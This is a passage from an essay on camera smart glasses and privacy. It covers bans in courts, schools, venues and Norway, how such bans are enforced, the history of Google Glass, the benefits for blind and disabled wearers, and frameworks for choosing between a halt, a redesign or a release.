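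Philadelphia's courts banned smart glasses on 30 March to protect witnesses and jurors from intimidation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly courts will ban all smart eyeglasses starting next week* (2026). Under the First Judicial District of Pennsylvania's *Smart Glasses Order*, staff turn away anyone with recording glasses unless the court has authorised them in writing beforehand.

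In England and Wales, court staff take Meta glasses from visitors at the entrance and return them at the exit. Winson, in *Users who bring Meta glasses into courts or tribunals will have them*, points out that visitors may still carry smartphones, which can record just as well. The difference makes sense because a guard can see someone raise a phone. Apart from any harm to bystanders, the courts also worry about coaching. Legal Cheek (2026) reported that the High Court found a litigant had been "assisted or coached" through smart glasses during cross-examination, and he lost his case as a result.

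Oslo banned camera glasses in its schools in August, according to The Express Tribune's *Countries weigh banning smart glasses over privacy concerns* (2026), a Reuters round-up. Norway's education minister asked every municipality to do the same. Fredrikstad first banned them in schools, then extended the ban to everyone who works with children, as Digi.no's *Senterpartiet vil innføre nasjonalt forbud mot KI-briller rundt barn* (2026) reported. Australia's public service minister, Katy Gallagher, asked in September for advice on whether to ban camera glasses from government workplaces and which exemptions to allow. The government had not announced a decision by 19 November.

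British pubs and cinemas have restricted camera glasses less than headlines suggested. *UK Venues Ban Meta Smart Glasses En Masse* (PetaPixel, 2026) reported an "outright ban" at Wetherspoon, a chain of more than 800 pubs. A day later, *UK Pub Chain Clarifies Smart Glasses 'Ban' Reports* (UC Today, 2026) reported the company's statement that it had no specific policy on the glasses. Its existing rule against covertly filming customers or staff applies to them as it does to phones. The UK Cinema Association said in August that many operators were introducing policies to prohibit or restrict the glasses, but Gaydio, carrying a Sky News report, said the association knew of no actual ban.

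Some private venues are stricter. DIYPhotography's *Meta's Camera Glasses Are Being Banned by UK Restaurants and Theatres* reports that the London restaurateur Jeremy King said he would never knowingly allow anything that invaded his guests' privacy. He can enforce this only if his waiters spot the camera.

In Sky News' *UK cinemas consider ban on Meta glasses* (2026), Meta responded to the cinemas that some places shouldn't be filmed at all but that "rules should be applied consistently", since phones have no recording light. Wetherspoon's rule treats phones and glasses alike, while the English courts' rule doesn't. But a rule that treats them alike is easier to break with glasses, so it doesn't protect bystanders equally from both devices.

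### Norway's temporary ban

Norway could become the first country with a national law on where people may use camera glasses. On 5 October 2026, its digitalisation ministry announced a temporary ban at selected places and an expert group to advise on permanent rules (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Vil innføre midlertidig forbud mot KI-briller*, 2026).

Reports disagree about how much the plan covers. Fortune's headline, *Norway floats temporary but total ban on AI glasses* (2026), is wrong. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Privacy concerns put smart glasses under scrutiny as Norway seeks temporary ban* (2026) that the government had expressly ruled out a total ban and would still allow the glasses in some places and for private use.

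Digi.no's *Regjeringen vil ha midlertidig forbud mot KI-briller på utvalgte steder* (2026) gives the fullest list, in three groups. The first covers places where the public gathers, such as parks, beaches, museums, shopping centres and amusement parks. The second covers places for children, including schools, kindergartens, playgrounds and youth clubs. The third covers places where privacy matters most, such as health institutions and gyms with changing rooms. The AP adds concerts and sporting events, and the government is also considering universities. The minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, described all of these as places the ban could cover, so the final list may be shorter.

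The government had promised parliament a bill "as soon as possible", but the ban was still a proposal on 21 November, according to Resvoll (2026) in *Meta om norsk KI-brille-forbud*. Meta's head of wearables told Norwegian journalists that he was not particularly enthusiastic about the plan and hoped the government would consider people who get great value from the glasses. The ministry plans exemptions for vulnerable groups and for socially useful purposes.

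According to Digi.no's *Forbrukerrådet ber kjedene stanse salget av KI-briller* (2026), Norway's data protection authority asked parliament in the summer to consider halting sales until rules exist, and the Consumer Council asked optician chains to stop selling the glasses in the meantime. Micaelsen's compromise is a ban limited to certain places. The AP reported that California's governor had just vetoed a milder measure, a bill to penalise people who use the glasses to record without permission in places such as changing rooms and doctors' offices.

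### Enforcing the rule at one door

As an invented example, suppose 300 people wearing glasses enter a courthouse one morning, and five of the pairs have cameras. A guard who spots four of the five, and wrongly suspects 2% of the other 295, will stop about ten people, six of them by mistake. Training would help, because the camera on a Ray-Ban Meta is visible from close up, but new brands will keep appearing. The guard could instead ask everyone to put their glasses in a tray. At five seconds a pair, that would take 25 minutes in total.

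Gizmodo reported in March that Philadelphia's courts had no plans to screen people's glasses at the entrance. Without screening, the courts' ban on camera glasses relies on honest visitors to obey it and on the threat of contempt proceedings to deter the rest.

Prescription lenses make rules against camera glasses harder to enforce. New York's courts advise visitors to bring an ordinary pair, and the hacker conference DEF CON gave its attendees similar advice, according to Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026). A witness who forgets may be unable to read the document a lawyer hands her. Cinemas had the same problem with Google Glass. The Verge (2014) reported that Homeland Security questioned a man who had worn a prescription version to a film, and that he later received free cinema passes.

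A spare pair doesn't help someone who uses camera glasses because of a disability. Barry's memo has no exception for disabled users, although American disability law requires public bodies to make reasonable modifications. Philadelphia's written authorisation works better for a hearing with a fixed date than for an unplanned visit. Micaelsen was open to exempting blind people, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Digitaliseringsministeren vurderer forbud mot KI-briller*.

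An exemption leaves staff to decide who qualifies. The pub chain Wetherspoon began asking for identification for assistance dogs after more people tried to bring in dogs with ID and jackets that anyone can buy online. BBC's *Wetherspoon dog policy could be breaking the law, watchdog says* reported that Britain's equality regulator had written to the company with concerns that this might be unlawful. A visually impaired customer, Megan Stephenson, said she felt humiliated when bar staff asked for her card. An exemption for glasses has the same problem, because anyone can claim it unless staff ask for proof, and asking means disabled customers have to prove their disability before they can order.

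Courts have staff to store the glasses, though Next Reality notes that nobody has explained who pays if a pair goes missing. A pub with two people behind the bar can't run a cloakroom for glasses that cost £359 or more. It can ask customers to take the glasses off or leave, but it generally has no right to seize them or look through customers' pictures. Wetherspoon therefore asks people to switch the camera off, though its staff can't easily check whether it is off.

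### Places without a door

Streets have no entrance where staff can check people and no manager to complain to. Train operators can set conditions of travel, but a conductor may pass through the carriage only once an hour. Norway's list includes parks and beaches, where police would have to approach people in sunglasses and ask to inspect the glasses. A ban there would still be of some use, because it would give other visitors a clear reason to object and police a simple offence to charge.

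Much of the documented harm, including the French cases and the one at the Boston pond, happens in places like these. Rules work best in courtrooms and changing rooms, which mostly restricted cameras before the glasses existed and where few incidents are known. Rules can keep that number low, which is worthwhile, but they do little for a woman on a pavement, who has to rely on the police, the maker's design and other people's disapproval.

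### What happened to Google Glass

Google Glass is the main test case for social disapproval of camera glasses. The 5 Point, a bar in Seattle, banned the headset before any customer had worn one there. Lost Lake, a bar with the same owner, did the same after a customer refused to take his off. NBC News' *Unbearable wearable* quotes Lost Lake's policy, which also told people not to film one another with any other technology. American cinemas required customers to put wearable devices away before the film. According to Cineuropa's *UK cinemas ban Google Glass*, British cinemas asked people not to bring them into the auditorium, whether or not a film was showing.

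People began calling Google Glass wearers "glassholes". In early 2014 Google advised wearers to ask permission before filming and to avoid earning the name. It began selling Glass to the American public that April and to the British public in June, and stopped in January 2015.

Critics of camera glasses often credit disapproval with that result, but there are at least three other explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
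|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | Bars and cinemas banned Glass, and strangers mocked its wearers | Meta has sold millions of pairs that raise the same objection |
| Price | Glass cost $1,500, nearly four times the starting price of Samsung's new pair | The limited stock in the first public sale ran out in a day |
| Usefulness | Google was selling a prototype, and put a former Apple executive in charge of a redesign | Some businesses went on buying later versions for years |
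| Looks | Meta put its camera in a Ray-Ban frame and sold far more | Meta's glasses were also cheaper and came with an AI assistant |

The factory versions of Glass help a little to separate these explanations. Employers decide what their workers wear, so insults in bars could hardly have hurt sales to factories, and firms care less than shoppers about price or looks. Google still stopped selling the business version in March 2023. Disapproval can't explain that, which makes it more likely that Glass wasn't useful enough.

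Glass's distinctive look also made disapproval possible, because people could object only to a headset they recognised. Glass is therefore some evidence that disapproval can hold back a conspicuous camera, but little evidence that it will hold back one that passes for ordinary sunglasses. Shaming a few thousand early buyers is also easier than shaming the millions who own Meta's glasses, some of whom will be the objector's friends.

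### The backlash against Meta's wearers

By the summer of 2026, people were calling Meta's product "pervert glasses". Fortune (2026) reported that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had promised to take down pick-up videos that harass people, and that Meta had removed accounts for breaking the policy. Campaigners hacked billboards in London, and some called for an end to sales, according to TechRadar's *Forget Wetherspoons*. Tom's Guide's *This major cruise line just banned Meta Ray-Ban and other smart glasses* reported that MSC had banned the glasses from its ships' public areas.

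Bell (2026) reported in July, in *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them*, that online hostility was affecting owners' habits. Such reporting can show that some owners have changed their habits, but not how many. Meta could find out from its app, which presumably records how often people connect their glasses.

Evidence on sales is mixed. McNeal (2026), in *The first national ban on smart glasses could happen soon*, reported that Hans Anders, a large Dutch eyewear chain, had decided to stop selling smart glasses, though its customers may still buy them elsewhere. Cluley (2026), in *Meta's Ray-Bans are being banned from pubs, restaurants, and theatres*, wrote in August that sales had tripled in a year to more than seven million pairs. But EssilorLuxottica reported seven million for 2025, before most of the bans, so the figure can't show that buyers were ignoring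 the bans.

The backlash is a more plausible cause of the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026, since the bans and the nickname were spreading by then, though some buyers may have been waiting for glasses from Google and Samsung. Comparing countries would be more informative. If sales slowed much more in Britain and Norway than in places with little hostile coverage, the backlash would be the most likely cause.

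Even a backlash that cut sales might protect bystanders less than the drop in sales would suggest. A father who films his children in the park will leave his glasses at home if wearing them embarrasses him, but embarrassment works much less well on a man who makes money by embarrassing women. If only considerate owners stopped filming, total filming would fall, but the women in the French reports would be no safer.

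### Getting used to cameras

Defenders of the glasses expect the hostility to fade, as it did with early handheld cameras. After Kodak began selling a simple one in 1888, newspapers complained of "camera fiends" who photographed women bathing. One seaside resort banned Kodaks from its beach, and for a time visitors could not take them into the Washington Monument. Within a generation, taking snapshots was a normal part of a family holiday, and hardly anyone would now think of banning cameras from a beach. Norway has proposed roughly that kind of ban for camera glasses.

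Americans accepted the camera but restricted one of the worst uses of its pictures. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, a young woman whose portrait a flour company had printed on thousands of advertisements without asking her. The public was angry, and the next year the state legislature banned the use of a person's picture in advertising without written consent.

Camera phones followed a similar course. The first popular models went on sale in Japan in 2000, and covert pictures of women on trains and escalators soon became a problem. Although no law required it, phone companies there made the cameras play a shutter sound that owners couldn't easily turn off. The phones became universal, but the covert pictures continued. According to widely reported police figures, there were more than 5,000 arrests for covert photography in 2021, nearly three times as many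 as in 2010. Part of the rise may be because there were more phones and victims were more willing to report. The rise might also have been steeper without the shutter sound. In 2023 Japan's parliament passed a national law against secret sexual photography. England and Wales had made "upskirting" a specific offence in 2019.

People got used to camera phones but went on objecting to their covert use. The French survey shows the same attitude to glasses: 86% would mind if a wearer filmed them without telling them, even after two decades of phones that can do the same. People also accepted phones partly because they could see one pointing at them, so that acceptance is weak evidence that they will come to accept a camera they can't see.

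Bystanders may stop complaining anyway. Several of the people Denning interviewed in Seattle in 2013 already expected cameras to record them in public, which could reflect resignation as easily as comfort. A regulator can relax if people have found that the glasses do little harm, but a drop in complaints is a bad reason to relax if people stopped objecting because it never helped. American courts might even treat that drop as proof that nobody expects privacy any more.

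A regulator could tell these apart by repeating the French survey every year and comparing the answers with the number of reports to helplines and police. If worry and reports both fall while the helplines stay well known and the glasses stay popular, the harm is probably shrinking. But if worry falls while women keep finding themselves in strangers' videos, people have given up.

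## Counting what would be lost if the glasses were not built

Even if bystanders stop complaining, the harm to them may remain, and critics can still ask whether anything justifies it. The fifth premise of the case for a halt is that the benefits of camera glasses don't outweigh the harm that design, law and manners fail to prevent. A benefit counts against a halt only if people couldn't get it another way, so it matters how little sensing each one needs. Some need no camera. Others need an outward-facing camera in public but no stored pictures, and a few need stored pictures too. Only naming people, which some blind wearers want, needs face recognition.

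### Benefits that don't need a camera

Live captions, which let a deaf person read what others are saying, need a microphone and a display but not a camera. A camera can help the software work out who is speaking. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, gives the Even Realities G1 and the Vuzix Z100 as examples of simple display glasses that suit this kind of use.

Even Realities markets the lack of a camera in its glasses as a feature. Its newer Even G2 shows messages and directions in the lens and has neither a camera nor a speaker. The company's chief executive, Will Wang, calls putting a camera in glasses "irresponsible" in Gizmodo's *Can Smart Glasses Ever Be Privacy-Friendly?*. He has an obvious interest in that view, but his product shows that smart glasses can offer much of what people want from them without filming anyone.

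Glasses like these still pick up speech. The $600 G2 discards the sound as soon as it has translated it, according to PetaPixel's *'A Douchebag With a Camera on Your Face'*. But if an app kept the captions, the wearer would have a searchable transcript of what the people around her said, and a halt on cameras would not prevent that.

Directions need only the wearer's location and a voice or screen, and reminders need less. In *Smart Glasses for Older Adults With Cognitive Impairment*, researchers chose the Ray-Ban Meta, Amazon's Echo Frames and the Vuzix Blade 2 for reminders, phone calls and GPS, and asked 14 people to try them. The participants liked the Ray-Ban Meta best, for its simple commands, useful functions, comfort and looks. None of the three functions needs a camera, and the Echo Frames don't have one.

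The evidence on memory aids is thin. A separate literature review, also titled *Smart Glasses for Older Adults With Cognitive Impairment*, covers 13 articles, only six of which describe people wearing the glasses. Only one of the six tested them exclusively on older adults with cognitive impairment. In another of the six, 30 older people tried Google Glass, and their main worry was falling. A camera would help answer questions such as where the wearer left her keys, but this requires the always-on sensing that bystanders have most reason to fear.

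Glasses can translate speech with a microphone and no camera. Translating a menu does require a camera, but a phone can do it in a few more seconds, and its owner points it at the menu rather than at the people at the next table.

### What the camera does for blind people

A blind wearer wants to know what is in front of her, so the camera has to face outwards. RNIB, a British sight loss charity, says the Ray-Ban Meta can read out menus, departure boards and signs, or connect the wearer to a sighted volunteer through the Be My Eyes service. Dan Shepherd of Blind Low Vision NZ expects such glasses to give his community fairer access to shops, public transport and health care.

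Results from trials are more mixed. Sridhar, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *NaviSense*, asked 12 blind and low-vision people to fetch a milk carton, party cups and a box of pasta from a shelf of eight household items. The participants used Ray-Ban Meta glasses, a phone running Be My AI (an app that describes pictures) and the researchers' own phone app, which guides the hand with sounds and vibrations. They fetched the right item in 56% of attempts with the glasses, 86% with Be My AI and 95% with the researchers' app. On average, they touched 4.4 wrong items with the glasses, 2.7 with Be My AI and 0.5 with the researchers' app.

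The glasses were faster than Be My AI, at 40.8 seconds per attempt against 64.2. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones and the person keeps trying, each success takes 40.8 ÷ 0.559, or about 73 seconds, with the glasses and 64.2 ÷ 0.857, or about 75, with Be My AI. That makes them about equal for finding pasta, since someone who notices she has the wrong box can put it back, but with tablets a mistake she doesn't notice could be dangerous. The participants preferred the phone apps, rating the glasses 1.9 out of 5, Be My AI 3.8 and the researchers' own app 4.6. The study had only twelve participants, and researchers tend to design tests that suit their own product, but that bias doesn't explain why Be My AI also beat the glasses.

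Much of the weakness probably lies in Meta's software, since a good description alone doesn't guide someone's hand to an object. In *Assisting the blind to reach daily objects using smart glasses* (Singh, Bhanushali and Luo, 2026), people took an average of 126 seconds to reach a target such as a red bottle or an empty chair with the Ray-Ban Meta, and 53 seconds with the researchers' own glasses, which told them which way to move.

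*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes a test of LifeInsight, a system that answers blind people's questions about everyday scenes. Thirteen people each tried six scenarios, and 63 of the 78 attempts (81%) succeeded. LifeInsight was less useful when the object was out of view or partly hidden, or when the camera captured the wrong object.

The best figure for Meta's glasses comes from the easiest test. For *Artificial Intelligence Smart Eyeglasses for the Detection and Description of Stationary Objects* (2026), six researchers tested the second-generation Ray-Ban Meta on themselves, mostly at a white tabletop, which is much less cluttered than an ordinary kitchen. The glasses identified common objects with 99% accuracy, according to Scimex's *Meta's smartglasses could help vision impaired people*, but did worse on colours, directions and counting. They read children's books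 better than standard text or handwriting.

These tools still seem to help most with reading. Healio's *AI tools demonstrate effectiveness at helping people with vision loss complete tasks* (2025) reports a trial of AI apps and glasses on 14 daily activities, in which they were most useful for text. But reading a sign while walking is harder than reading a letter on a table. *Evaluating OCR Performance for Assistive Technology* (2026) compared cameras on a seven-metre walk towards a sign. Average accuracy was 0.144 for the Meta glasses and 0.494 for the main camera of an iPhone 15 Pro Max. The glasses had about 43% of the phone's accuracy when the sign was seen head-on, but only 11% at an angle of 30 degrees. Software updates may narrow the gap, but they can't change the camera hardware.

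On this evidence, the main advantage of the glasses over a phone is a free hand. Someone with a white cane has one hand left, and holding up a phone uses it. The shelf test couldn't measure what a free hand is worth at a bus stop in the rain, and Sridhar and colleagues acknowledged that holding a phone steady can be tiring. RNIB says the glasses don't replace a cane or guide dog.

Researchers know too little about which of these tasks matter most. Gamage, Do and colleagues (2025), in *What do Blind and Low-Vision People Really Want from Assistive Smart Devices?*, collected 646 recent studies of AI aids and found almost no research into whether the tasks and devices matched what blind people wanted.

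### What disabled wearers say about a ban

Colin Hughes, a former BBC producer with muscular dystrophy, can't lift or operate a phone. In Aestumanda's *Calling smart glasses 'predator technology' ignores disabled people who rely on them* (2026), he describes using the Ray-Ban Meta to make a video call by voice while showing a friend around London. He also filmed his elderly parents walking into his living room after more than three years apart. He could ask someone else to hold a phone, but he wants help to be a choice and not a constant requirement. He writes that he would feel less safe, less connected and less independent if he lost the glasses.

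Hughes thinks stigma can stop people from wearing the glasses before any law does. SmarterArticles' *Pervert Glasses, Real Harm* (2026) describes a letter to the Guardian in which Aled Brassington, an optometrist near Manchester, made a similar point. Most of the people who buy Ray-Ban Metas from him have a visual impairment or a learning difficulty, and one can barely read. After a week of headlines about "pervert glasses", his patients worried that strangers would assume the worst of them. According to the same article, RNIB and the charity Guide Dogs warned in October that venue bans could exclude disabled people, and urged venues to accept the glasses as a reasonable adjustment under equality law.

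Using a phone instead of camera glasses doesn't free disabled people from worrying about bystanders. *NavSight in the Wild* (2026) is a study of a phone app that helps people with low vision find their way outdoors. Ten participants felt comfortable using it in public, partly because it drew less attention to their sight loss than a cane, and two did not. Four felt less comfortable in crowds, and one said that "it may look like you are filming people". The visibility that critics want warns bystanders, but it also makes disabled people feel awkward because they may be suspected of filming.

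Few of these objections count against a redesign. Hughes supports a clear recording light, a sound where appropriate and more processing on the device, and he opposes identifying strangers. His main reservation is about requiring a spoken command before recording, because some disabled people can't speak or have speech that the software doesn't recognise. The White Hatter's *Accessibility Shouldn't Be a Shield for Poor Technology Design & Privacy Concerns* (2026) argues that help for blind people should never protect companies from scrutiny. Hughes would agree, since he says he doesn't trust Meta uncritically either.

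### Recording for the wearer's own protection

Some wearers are at risk themselves. Hughes says the glasses let him call someone or record when he can't reach for a phone, and he also uses them to document places he can't get into. A driver stopped by police could record the officer without reaching for anything, which matters if the officer might mistake a phone for a weapon. Only these benefits need both an outward-facing camera and stored footage, and they sometimes depend on the other person not knowing about the recording.

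That last need conflicts with every proposal to make the camera obvious. The driver may be happy for the officer to see a light, because officers may behave better when they know someone is filming. But a woman gathering evidence against a violent partner could be in more danger if the glasses lit up or beeped. A maker can't design a light that fails only for victims, so a light that always worked would remove much of this benefit even if the glasses stayed on sale. Her partner could also use a pair with a poor light against her.

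A phone recording sound in a pocket is a partial substitute, but it captures no images, and the recording might be illegal in American states that require everyone's consent. Hughes's account is one man's experience and doesn't show how often such footage has helped anyone. The benefit could be very large for a few people, but a decision-maker has little basis for putting a number on it.

### Substitutes that keep a camera

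Glasses without a camera would offer a blind person very little. The Even G2, for example, has no speaker, and she can't read its display. The realistic substitutes for her keep a camera and change something else.

A phone can be hands-free. *InSight* (2026) describes a navigation aid in which a neck bracket holds the phone on the chest. The user keeps the white cane and hears descriptions of the route and the objects ahead through headphones that leave the ears open. Bystanders can easily see a phone on someone's chest, which is an advantage for them but a drawback for a user who doesn't want to stand out. Someone like Hughes would need another person to put the bracket on him.

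Glasses could also discard each image after using it. Brilliant Labs designed its Halo glasses to take a low-resolution image, let the AI interpret it and then delete it, though the company had not yet launched them when Gizmodo described them. Its code is open, so experts could check whether the images are deleted. The Dutch groups suing Meta would accept an exception for people with poor sight if their glasses can't record, and this design would come close to meeting that condition. Wearers would lose the ability to take family photos or record evidence. The low resolution might also make small print harder to read, which would make the glasses less useful to blind people where they help most.

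Makers already sell camera glasses designed for people with sight loss, but they cost more than Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which started at $299. EchoVision cost $599 before any AI subscription, and a pair from Envision and Solos cost $699, including a year of software that costs $10 a month afterwards (Philstar, 2026). Over three years, the Envision pair would cost $939, about three times as much as the Ray-Ban Meta glasses. A review for the American Foundation for the Blind attributes Meta's lower price to the company not having designed its glasses for blind people.

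Envision's chief executive, Karthik Mahadevan, doubts that a company can be "both affordable and only serving a niche". His doubt is reasonable, because development costs more per pair when fewer pairs are sold. If a model cost $70 million to develop (an invented figure), that would be $10 a pair over seven million pairs but $700 a pair over 100,000. The vale.rocks blog post *Camera Glasses Regulation* raises the same fear, that selling the glasses only as an aid would end commercial investment in them.

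Britain's Liberal Democrats proposed such a scheme in their *Stop the SpecsOffenders* plan of 30 November. Buyers of camera glasses would have to show a certificate of vision impairment or an assessment by a low vision professional from the National Health Service. Only authorised retailers could sell the glasses, and passing them on would carry penalties. The government may be considering something similar. The safeguarding minister, Satvir Kaur, has said that it is looking at "restricting the sale to certain users" (quoted in Self 2026, *Lib Dems*).

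The plan would exclude Hughes, whose eyesight is not the problem, and Brassington's customer who can barely read. In Aestumanda's *My smart glasses have one camera. This Waymo has 29*, Hughes objects to any such plan because someone would have to decide which impairments qualify. He adds that a bystander loses just as much privacy whether or not the wearer has a disability. That is true of a single encounter, but fewer wearers would mean fewer encounters. If 1% of people own a pair, someone who passes 100 strangers has a 63% chance of passing a wearer. If only one person in 2,000 did, the chance would be about 5%. A society can also accept more risk for a serious need than for a convenience, as it does when it reserves parking spaces for disabled drivers. Hughes's objection to having someone decide who qualifies is stronger, and so is his fear of a return to expensive, conspicuous equipment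 that doesn't connect to the services his friends use.

Less would be lost if the glasses were built but supplied only for work. The CNIL's G7 compendium describes surgeons streaming an operation to a distant expert, technicians following repair instructions and warehouse staff finding items. Employers control these places and can tell everyone in them about the camera. Self-employed people, such as tattoo artists who film their work, might find it harder to get a pair.

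A full halt covers only glasses for general use, so specialist aids and work equipment could stay on sale. The table is based on the assumption that they do.

| Benefit | Minimum sensing needed | Substitute available | Remaining loss under a full halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions and reading for blind people | Outward-facing camera, no storage | Be My AI on a phone; Envision or EchoVision glasses | Higher prices and less choice, or a hand taken up by a phone |
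| Captions for deaf people | Microphone and display | Vuzix Z100, Even Realities glasses | Small, mainly help with telling who is speaking |
| Translation | Microphone for speech, a brief picture for text | Phone; Even G2 for speech | A few seconds for each menu or sign |
| Directions | Location | Phone, camera-free glasses | Almost none for sighted people |
| Hands-free work | Often a camera, but inside a workplace | Glasses that an employer supplies | Small, if makers keep producing them |
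| Reminders | Clock and microphone | Phone, Echo Frames | Almost none |
| First-person photos | Outward-facing camera and storage | Phone, or a visible camera on the chest or helmet | Convenience for most people, but independence for those who can't hold a phone |
| Evidence for people at risk | Outward-facing camera and storage, sometimes covert | Phone, sound recording | Possibly serious for a few, and unmeasured |

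If a halt or its economic effects drove the specialist makers out of business too, the first row would become a heavy loss. Someone who couldn't hold a phone and a cane at the same time would then have no product to buy. If those makers survived, public money could cover much of the difference. Paying an extra $640 over three years for each of 100,000 blind users would cost $64 million, which is small next to the revenue from millions of mainstream pairs.

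That money would not help Hughes unless the specialist glasses also took photos, made calls and worked entirely by voice. He cites official British figures of 16.7 million disabled people, about a quarter of whom, or roughly four million, have impaired dexterity. He warns against treating such numbers as a forecast of demand, since many of these people can use a phone or don't want the glasses.

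## Choosing between a halt, a redesign and a release

Someone deciding whether to sell camera glasses has to weigh what Colin Hughes would lose without them against what Alice lost when a stranger filmed her and put the video online. The two losses can't be measured in the same unit. Four tests can help with decisions like this, though each has a weakness that a company or a campaigner could exploit.

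### Cost and benefit when outsiders pay

The simplest test is whether the benefits of the glasses outweigh the harms. Buyers weigh these for themselves, but the price they pay doesn't reflect the harm to bystanders, which economists call a negative externality. Strong sales therefore can't show that the glasses do more good than harm, and a fair calculation has to include that harm.

If each of France's roughly half a million owners gets €100 a year (an invented figure) of value beyond what the glasses cost, the total benefit is €50 million a year. The helpline e-Enfance received about 30 reports in nine months, or about 40 a year. If one victim in 100 contacts it, there are 4,000 victims a year, and the benefits exceed the harm only if the average victim's loss is less than €12,500. That threshold is €125,000 if one victim in ten contacts the helpline, and €1,250 if one in 1,000 does. Nobody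 knows the reporting rate, so an honest analyst could conclude either that the benefits exceed the harm or that they don't.

Better data wouldn't remove the moral difficulty. Half a million mild pleasures can add up to more than a few thousand humiliations, but the people who enjoy the glasses don't compensate the women who are humiliated. A levy on each pair could pay for a compensation fund, though only women who had found the clips of themselves could claim from it.

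### Proportionality

European courts use proportionality mainly to judge government measures. They ask whether a measure serves a legitimate end, whether a less harmful one would serve that end equally well, and whether the remaining harm is excessive. The second question is the most useful for glasses, since many of their benefits can be had without a camera, or without storing pictures.

Whether camera glasses are needed depends on how the reviewer describes their purpose. A phone is good enough for remembering a holiday, but only a camera on the head can film a climb from the climber's viewpoint while both hands are on the rock. A maker who writes the description can make it narrow enough for any product to pass, so someone outside the product team should write it first.

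The same test applies to a ban. A legislature that ended all sales would restrict people like Hughes and would have to show that a narrower rule, such as a compulsory light, would not be enough. A company needs much less justification for not selling the glasses, because nobody has a right to make Meta produce them.

### Precaution

Precaution means acting against a serious and irreversible harm before the proof is complete. Strangers can copy a clip before its owner deletes it, and nobody can change their face after a company has computed a faceprint. Sales are hard to reverse too. At Meta's rate in the first half of 2026, a legislature that waited a year for better evidence would face about seven million more pairs. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, writing that a new technology is easy to change before people can foresee its effects and expensive to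 change once they know them.

Norway's proposed temporary ban is a precaution of this kind. According to McNeal, it would give the government time to decide which devices to cover and whether permanent rules are necessary. Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on three quantities:

p × L > D

A delay is justified if pL > D, where p is the chance that the glasses turn out to be seriously harmful, L is the harm that later rules couldn't undo, and D is the benefit that people lose during the delay. If p is 10%, L has to be more than ten times D. The formula assumes that the delay will reveal whether the glasses are seriously harmful. Norway can learn from countries where the glasses remain on sale, but if every country waited, nobody would learn much about their effects.

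Bans can also do irreversible harm, because a disabled person who loses two years of independence doesn't get them back. Precaution is therefore a reason to choose whichever decision is easier to reverse, which isn't always the stricter one. A company that leaves out face recognition now can add it next year, but removing it after blind people had come to rely on it would be cruel.

### Consent that nobody can obtain

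Selinger and Hartzog (2019), in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, argue that consent is a broken way to regulate face surveillance because individuals can't see the risks and their separate choices don't protect shared interests. For example, if nearly everyone at a march had agreed to recognition, the few who hadn't would stand out because the system couldn't name them. Camera glasses have a more basic problem, because the wearer usually doesn't ask for consent.

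If consent were always necessary, though, nobody could photograph a busy square or film a police officer. An alternative is to ask which rule people would accept if they didn't know whether they would be the wearer or the bystander. In the French survey, 36% wanted a pair and 86% would mind covert filming, so many people might accept glasses that made their filming obvious. But hypothetical agreement isn't consent, and a majority that bears little of the harm could agree to a rule at the expense of the women who bear most of it.

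### Why a halt might work better than rules

The main reasons to prefer a halt over regulation concern what happens after the glasses are on sale. This Week in Security's *Reframing smart glasses as 'pervert glasses'* argues that companies can more easily justify new surveillance features once customers own the hardware. It also quotes the sociotechnologist Sarah Saska, who expects cameras on millions of faces to become "infrastructure" for police, immigration agencies and employers.

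Meta's face-recognition feature, NameTag, shows how this could happen. *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* (Mehrotra and Cameron, 2026) reports that the code arrived over several updates. According to The Next Web, a few fragments remained after Meta removed it, including an inactive link meant to open a recognised person's profile.

Updates can also help bystanders, as Meta's July change to its tamper protection may do. A law could treat each major new capability as a new product that needs approval. Engineers can also build some limits into the hardware. A lamp wired to the camera's power supply would light whenever the camera ran, and no update could turn it off. The risk of harmful updates is therefore a strong reason to distrust promises about software, but a weaker reason to halt a product with physical limits.

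The second argument is that each small loss of privacy makes the next one seem normal. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), which Hartzog and Selinger wrote with Johanna Gunawan, distinguishes "nicks" from "chops". A nick exposes people a little more but carries little risk of immediate harm, while a chop carries a significant risk of immediate harm. The article proposes telling them apart by how much a technology makes surveillance cheaper, breaks existing norms and gives power to the watchers, and by how many people it affects. Its example of a chop is Clearview AI, a company that copied billions of photos from the web to build a face search for police. Its examples of nicks include eyeglasses with a camera, which might annoy people but which few would want to ban.

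The article warns that lawmakers ignore small losses of privacy, which it calls nicks, and that people then judge each new product against the last one. If people accept any step that adds no more than 10% to the exposure they are used to, 25 steps of 10% would bring them to almost 11 times their original exposure (1.1^25), although nobody accepted an elevenfold increase. The article's main case is Amazon's Ring doorbells. Ring sold more than 1.4 million devices in 2020, despite earlier reports of serious privacy problems, and customers who already lived with security cameras saw little new in them.

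A slide like this can stop, however. Facebook closed its face tagging system after years of use, and camera phones haven't made people accept covert filming. Ambrose offers police body cameras as a case in which public opinion became more favorable. Hartzog and his colleagues could cite the same change as people growing used to surveillance, so the change alone doesn't show who is right. Growing acceptance could undo a ban too, because legislators can repeal it if the public stops caring. The argument does give legislators good reason to write limits that don't depend on what people currently expect.

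The third argument is that the harm falls on people who can't sue. If 10,000 bystanders each lost €5 worth of privacy, they would lose €50,000 in total, but none would hire a lawyer over €5. *Privacy Nicks* argues that American law makes this worse by ignoring harms that add up slowly. In June the Massachusetts House unanimously passed a privacy bill that would let people sue. The Next Web describes those people as "aggrieved users", and if the bill covers only users, it would give nothing to a bystander who has never used the product. European bystanders are somewhat better off, because consumer groups can sue without waiting for a victim.

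### The case for banning face recognition

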